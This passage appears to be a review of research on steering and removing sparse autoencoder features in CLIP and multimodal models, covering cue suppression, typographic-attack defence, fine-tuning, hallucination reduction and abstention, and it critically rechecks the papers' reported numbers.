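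For a larger test, the researchers set one feature at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that most strongly activate the feature.

| Input | Features tested | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

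For comparison, ImageNet photographs have an average similarity of 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the correct one. The gains from steering are 48 and 53 per cent of the range between these two values. The paper describes the gain as about 22 per cent of this range, but that figure is the increase over the unsteered score of 0.212, so steering works better than the paper's summary suggests.

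The test covers only features from the first group of this nested SAE, a group that must reconstruct every representation on its own, so it does not show how well steering works across the whole dictionary. A one-word answer also cannot reveal side effects, since the word "pencil" replaces the correct answer. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the gain is specific to each feature.

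### How many features can steer CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures how precisely a feature steers CLIP's choice among 5,000 words. The researchers set the feature to 150 on every image patch and add up the squared changes in the words' probabilities. The feature's steerability is the average of this sum over images. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores close to 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

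Of 12,000 features tested at the last layer, 1,322 (11 per cent) scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One feature steered CLIP to "dragon", while another spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". A high score does not guarantee a coherent concept, because a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5.

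The paper reports that features give access to about 550 words, compared with about 50 for CLIP's original coordinates. The researchers sampled a quarter of each, or about 12,000 features and 192 coordinates, so the coordinates reached more words per direction tried. The dictionary's advantage is that it offers more directions, and this test doesn't show that each one steers better.

### Suppressing misleading cues

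The same paper removes features to stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues. In CelebA, where CLIP classifies celebrities as male or female, the misleading cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, where it distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, the cue is the background. The researchers selected features that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it, then set them to zero. They used a validation set to choose the minimum difference in activation.

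The table gives accuracy on the group that CLIP classifies worst. In the relaxed setting, the researchers allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent on the validation set.

| Test | Original CLIP | Best result, removing coordinates | Best result, removing SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 80.6% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
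| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 22.4% | 36.6% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly in all four of the best SAE results, and removing random features changed almost nothing. But the strict gains are tiny. The percentages imply that CLIP correctly classified six more of the 180 faces in CelebA's worst group and 14 more of the 642 birds in Waterbirds' worst group. The comparison also favours the SAEs, because their best CelebA result was chosen from nearly 60 combinations of SAE and layer, while the best result for coordinates was chosen from only 12. The relaxed gains are harder to explain by chance, but even with them, accuracy on the worst group of waterbirds is far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

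Misleading written words, as in the "iPod" example, are a harder test because a specialised defence, Defense-Prefix, already exists. It trains an extra token placed before each class name in the text. For the SAE defence, the researchers compared ordinary photographs with copies that had a wrong word written on them, and removed the 495 features that responded to the writing or pointed in similar directions. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading words.

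| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Removing SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing features works about as well as the specialised defence on two of the sets and worse on the third, where combining the two methods helps most. Removing the features lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. It may harm CLIP's ability to read text more, because without these features CLIP might fail to recognise a shop by its sign, and ImageNet accuracy would barely reflect that.

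### Fine-tuning with a dictionary as a guide

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but can weaken it elsewhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) also found that after ordinary fine-tuning, the original dictionary no longer explained any of the variance and only 19 per cent of its features stayed active.

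Their method, SAE-FT, uses an SAE trained on the original CLIP as a constraint. Let $\Delta a$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to an image's vector and $\Delta z$ the change in its activations. The training loss gains two penalties:

$$\lambda_1 \Big\lVert \Delta a - \sum_k \Delta z_k\, d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{c} \sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}} |z_k|.$$

The left-hand penalty keeps the change within what the dictionary can express. The right-hand penalty discourages the activation of features that were inactive for the image before, so fine-tuning mostly adjusts the strength of features that were already active. For example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the pirate-ship feature was stronger than the schooner feature, and CLIP classified the image correctly.

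The table compares SAE-FT with a plain penalty on the squared length of $\Delta a$. The last column averages the results on art, sketches, difficult photographs and new photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | Other versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Plain penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Almost all the benefit comes from keeping the vectors close to the originals, which requires no dictionary. SAE-FT did better than the plain penalty on animal photographs from unfamiliar camera traps (F1 of 38.1 against 34.7), a task on which the original CLIP is weak, but the two tied on satellite images. SAE-FT also keeps 78 per cent of the original features active, compared with 67 per cent, which makes the fine-tuned model easier to compare with the original. SAE-FT does not change features when the finished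 model runs, so these results provide little evidence of what any single feature does.

### Reducing hallucinated objects

Multimodal language models often describe objects that are not in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. SAVE, a method from early 2026, steers SAE features to reduce this error. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronEye* that SAVE chooses its features in advance and uses the same ones for every question.

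Their own method groups SAE features into 64 clusters, such as people or clothing, and uses the question to choose which clusters to strengthen and on which patches. It targets visual reasoning more than hallucination. On the benchmark CV-Bench, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 78.5 to 81.6 and its score on distance questions by 9.5 points. LLaVA-1.6-7B's score rose 12.1 points on spatial relations but fell 8.3 on counting and 3.3 on depth. The method also trains several small modules on questions and answers, so the gains may not come from the features alone.

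*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) uses features to choose training examples instead. Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour the better one. Other language models often judge which response is better, but they reward style. When Liang and colleagues added phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 responses without changing the claims, all three judges they tested gave higher scores.

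Their SAE reserves some features for image tokens, some for text tokens, and some for both. If $S_V$ is the set of shared features active on the image and $S_T$ the set active on the response, the response's score is

$$\frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}.$$

If a response activates ten shared features and the image activates eight of them, the score is 0.8. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one. For COCO, the table shows the share of responses that contain a hallucinated object. For AMBER, another benchmark, it shows the share of objects in the picture that responses mention. Each cell gives the result before training, after training with a judge's labels, and after training with the SAE's labels.

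| Model | Responses with a hallucinated object | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.8%; 52.0%; 29.0% | 51.8%; 54.3%; 48.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 58.2%; 49.6%; 36.6% | 51.8%; 54.8%; 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 34.4%; 38.0%; 29.8% | 71.2%; 71.2%; 72.5% |

The SAE's labels halve the hallucination rate of the smaller LLaVA model, but both LLaVA models mention fewer of the objects in the image, so part of the gain may come from saying less. Long responses have more chances to activate a feature that the image does not support, so short ones probably score better. When Liang and colleagues used pairs written by the model itself, which differed less in length, the smaller LLaVA hallucinated in 33.4 per cent of responses and mentioned 51.0 per cent of objects. Most of the improvement therefore remained, with almost no loss of coverage. As with SAE-FT, the finished model runs without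 any change to its features.

### Declining to answer

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steer LLaVA-1.6 directly to make it decline questions that the picture cannot answer. They use the SAEs that Rajaram and colleagues published. To find suitable features, they made unanswerable questions, for example by pairing a question with the wrong picture. They then picked three features that were most active when LLaVA correctly declined (set $A$) and three that were most active when it correctly answered (set $C$). Steering changes every token of the prompt, including the image tokens:

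$$a' = a + g\,\alpha\Big(\sum_{k \in A} d_k - \sum_{k \in C} d_k\Big).$$

The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the features in $A$ are already active, which limits the effect on answerable questions.

Unlike most work on images, this study compares its method with simpler ones. On UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the main measure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is low if either accuracy is low. MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and the model has to get both right. The table shows the average across MM-UPD's three parts.

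| Method | UNK-VQA, answerable | UNK-VQA, unanswerable | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 | 38.4% |
| Prompt that encourages declining | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 | 46.8% |
| Rejecting low-probability answers | 31.1% | 44.8% | 36.7 | 48.1% |
| Raising the score of the "decline" option | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 | 40.2% |
| Steering without a dictionary | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 | 40.2% |
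| Steering random features | – | – | 35.6 | 38.1% |
| Steering selected features | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 | 44.4% |
| Selected features and prompt | 4.0% | 95.8% | 7.6 | 49.2% |

Changing random features has almost no effect, so the choice of features matters. As a side effect, changing the selected features makes LLaVA lose about one in six of its correct answers on UNK-VQA.

It is less clear that steering needs a dictionary. On UNK-VQA, steering the raw vectors scores within half a point of steering the selected features, and its scores on both benchmarks fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals for those features. Raising the score of the "decline" option by 2 instead of 1 gives a harmonic mean of 38.0, although choosing that value from the test results inflates the method's score.

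The prompt makes LLaVA decline almost everything on UNK-VQA, but it beats steering on MM-UPD. Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improves on the prompt in all three parts of MM-UPD, but their figures show this only for the part where the question does not fit the picture. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, steering beats the prompt on both benchmarks, though rejecting uncertain answers does slightly better than steering on MM-UPD.

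The wording of the "decline" option may matter as much as steering. When Hasanov and colleagues changed it to "The image does not provide enough information", they reported that steering raised the harmonic mean from 34.8 to 38.4. But the accuracies in the same table give harmonic means of 38.4 without steering (from 32.9 and 46.1 per cent) and 36.4 with it (from 25.6 and 63.0 per cent). If those accuracies are right, the new wording alone worked about as well as steering had with the old wording, and adding steering made the result worse.

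### Steering compared with prompting in text models

For language models, *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that SAE steering did worse than several simple baselines and much worse than prompting. It scores responses on fluency, on following the instruction, and on including a target concept. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported better results for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They chose features whose activations matched the topic tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, steering these features worked about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting was still better.

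Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because each feature had its own steering strength, while *AxBench* used one strength for all features. The tags were also simpler targets than the older descriptions, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled" damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

No comparably broad benchmark seems to exist for images. Besides the abstention results, the closest evidence is Rajaram and colleagues' test on LLaVA-NeXT, in which steering with a few features worked about as well as steering with a difference-of-means direction. This is a good sign that the dictionary describes the model well, but it doesn't justify training a dictionary just for steering, since the simpler method works about as well.

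### What a successful edit proves

Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally uses the feature, partly because the edit can be much larger than a natural activation. Suppose later layers detect pencils along a direction $w$, and a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with $w$. At a natural activation of 3, the feature adds 0.3 to the pencil signal. At 100, it adds 10, which could be more than a real pencil would add. The model would then write about pencils even though the feature normally contributes almost nothing. The experiments on LLaVA and CLIP used values of 100 and 150, and vectors that far along one direction may never occur naturally.

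Steering also tests a feature's direction much more than its activations. In the formula $a + (\alpha - z_k)\,d_k$, the encoder's activation $z_k$ hardly matters when $\alpha$ is large, so the result depends almost entirely on the direction $d_k$. A feature could make a model write about pencils when steered and still be active on pictures without pencils. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a label that might otherwise reflect quirks of one dataset. This is reasonable for the direction's effect, but the activations need a separate test, such as checking whether they change when a photograph is edited to add or remove an object.

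Removing a feature from ordinary inputs avoids extreme values and comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it. Batra and colleagues' removal of spatial features from PaliGemma 2 is a good example because it hardly affected performance on general questions. But if removal has no effect, other features or the reconstruction error may carry the same concept. Removal may also have an effect because the direction carries something else that the task needs. For example, deleting image-only and text-only features closed the modality gap but made retrieval worse.

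A stricter test would use only activation values that the feature reaches on real images. Researchers could record a pencil feature's activations in a photograph with a pencil, copy them to the same patches of a version without the pencil, and then do the reverse. They would compare the effects with those of a same-sized change in a random direction. If LLaVA started mentioning a pencil after the first swap and stopped after the second, while describing everything else as before, that would be much better evidence that it uses the feature than getting it to write a poem about pencils.
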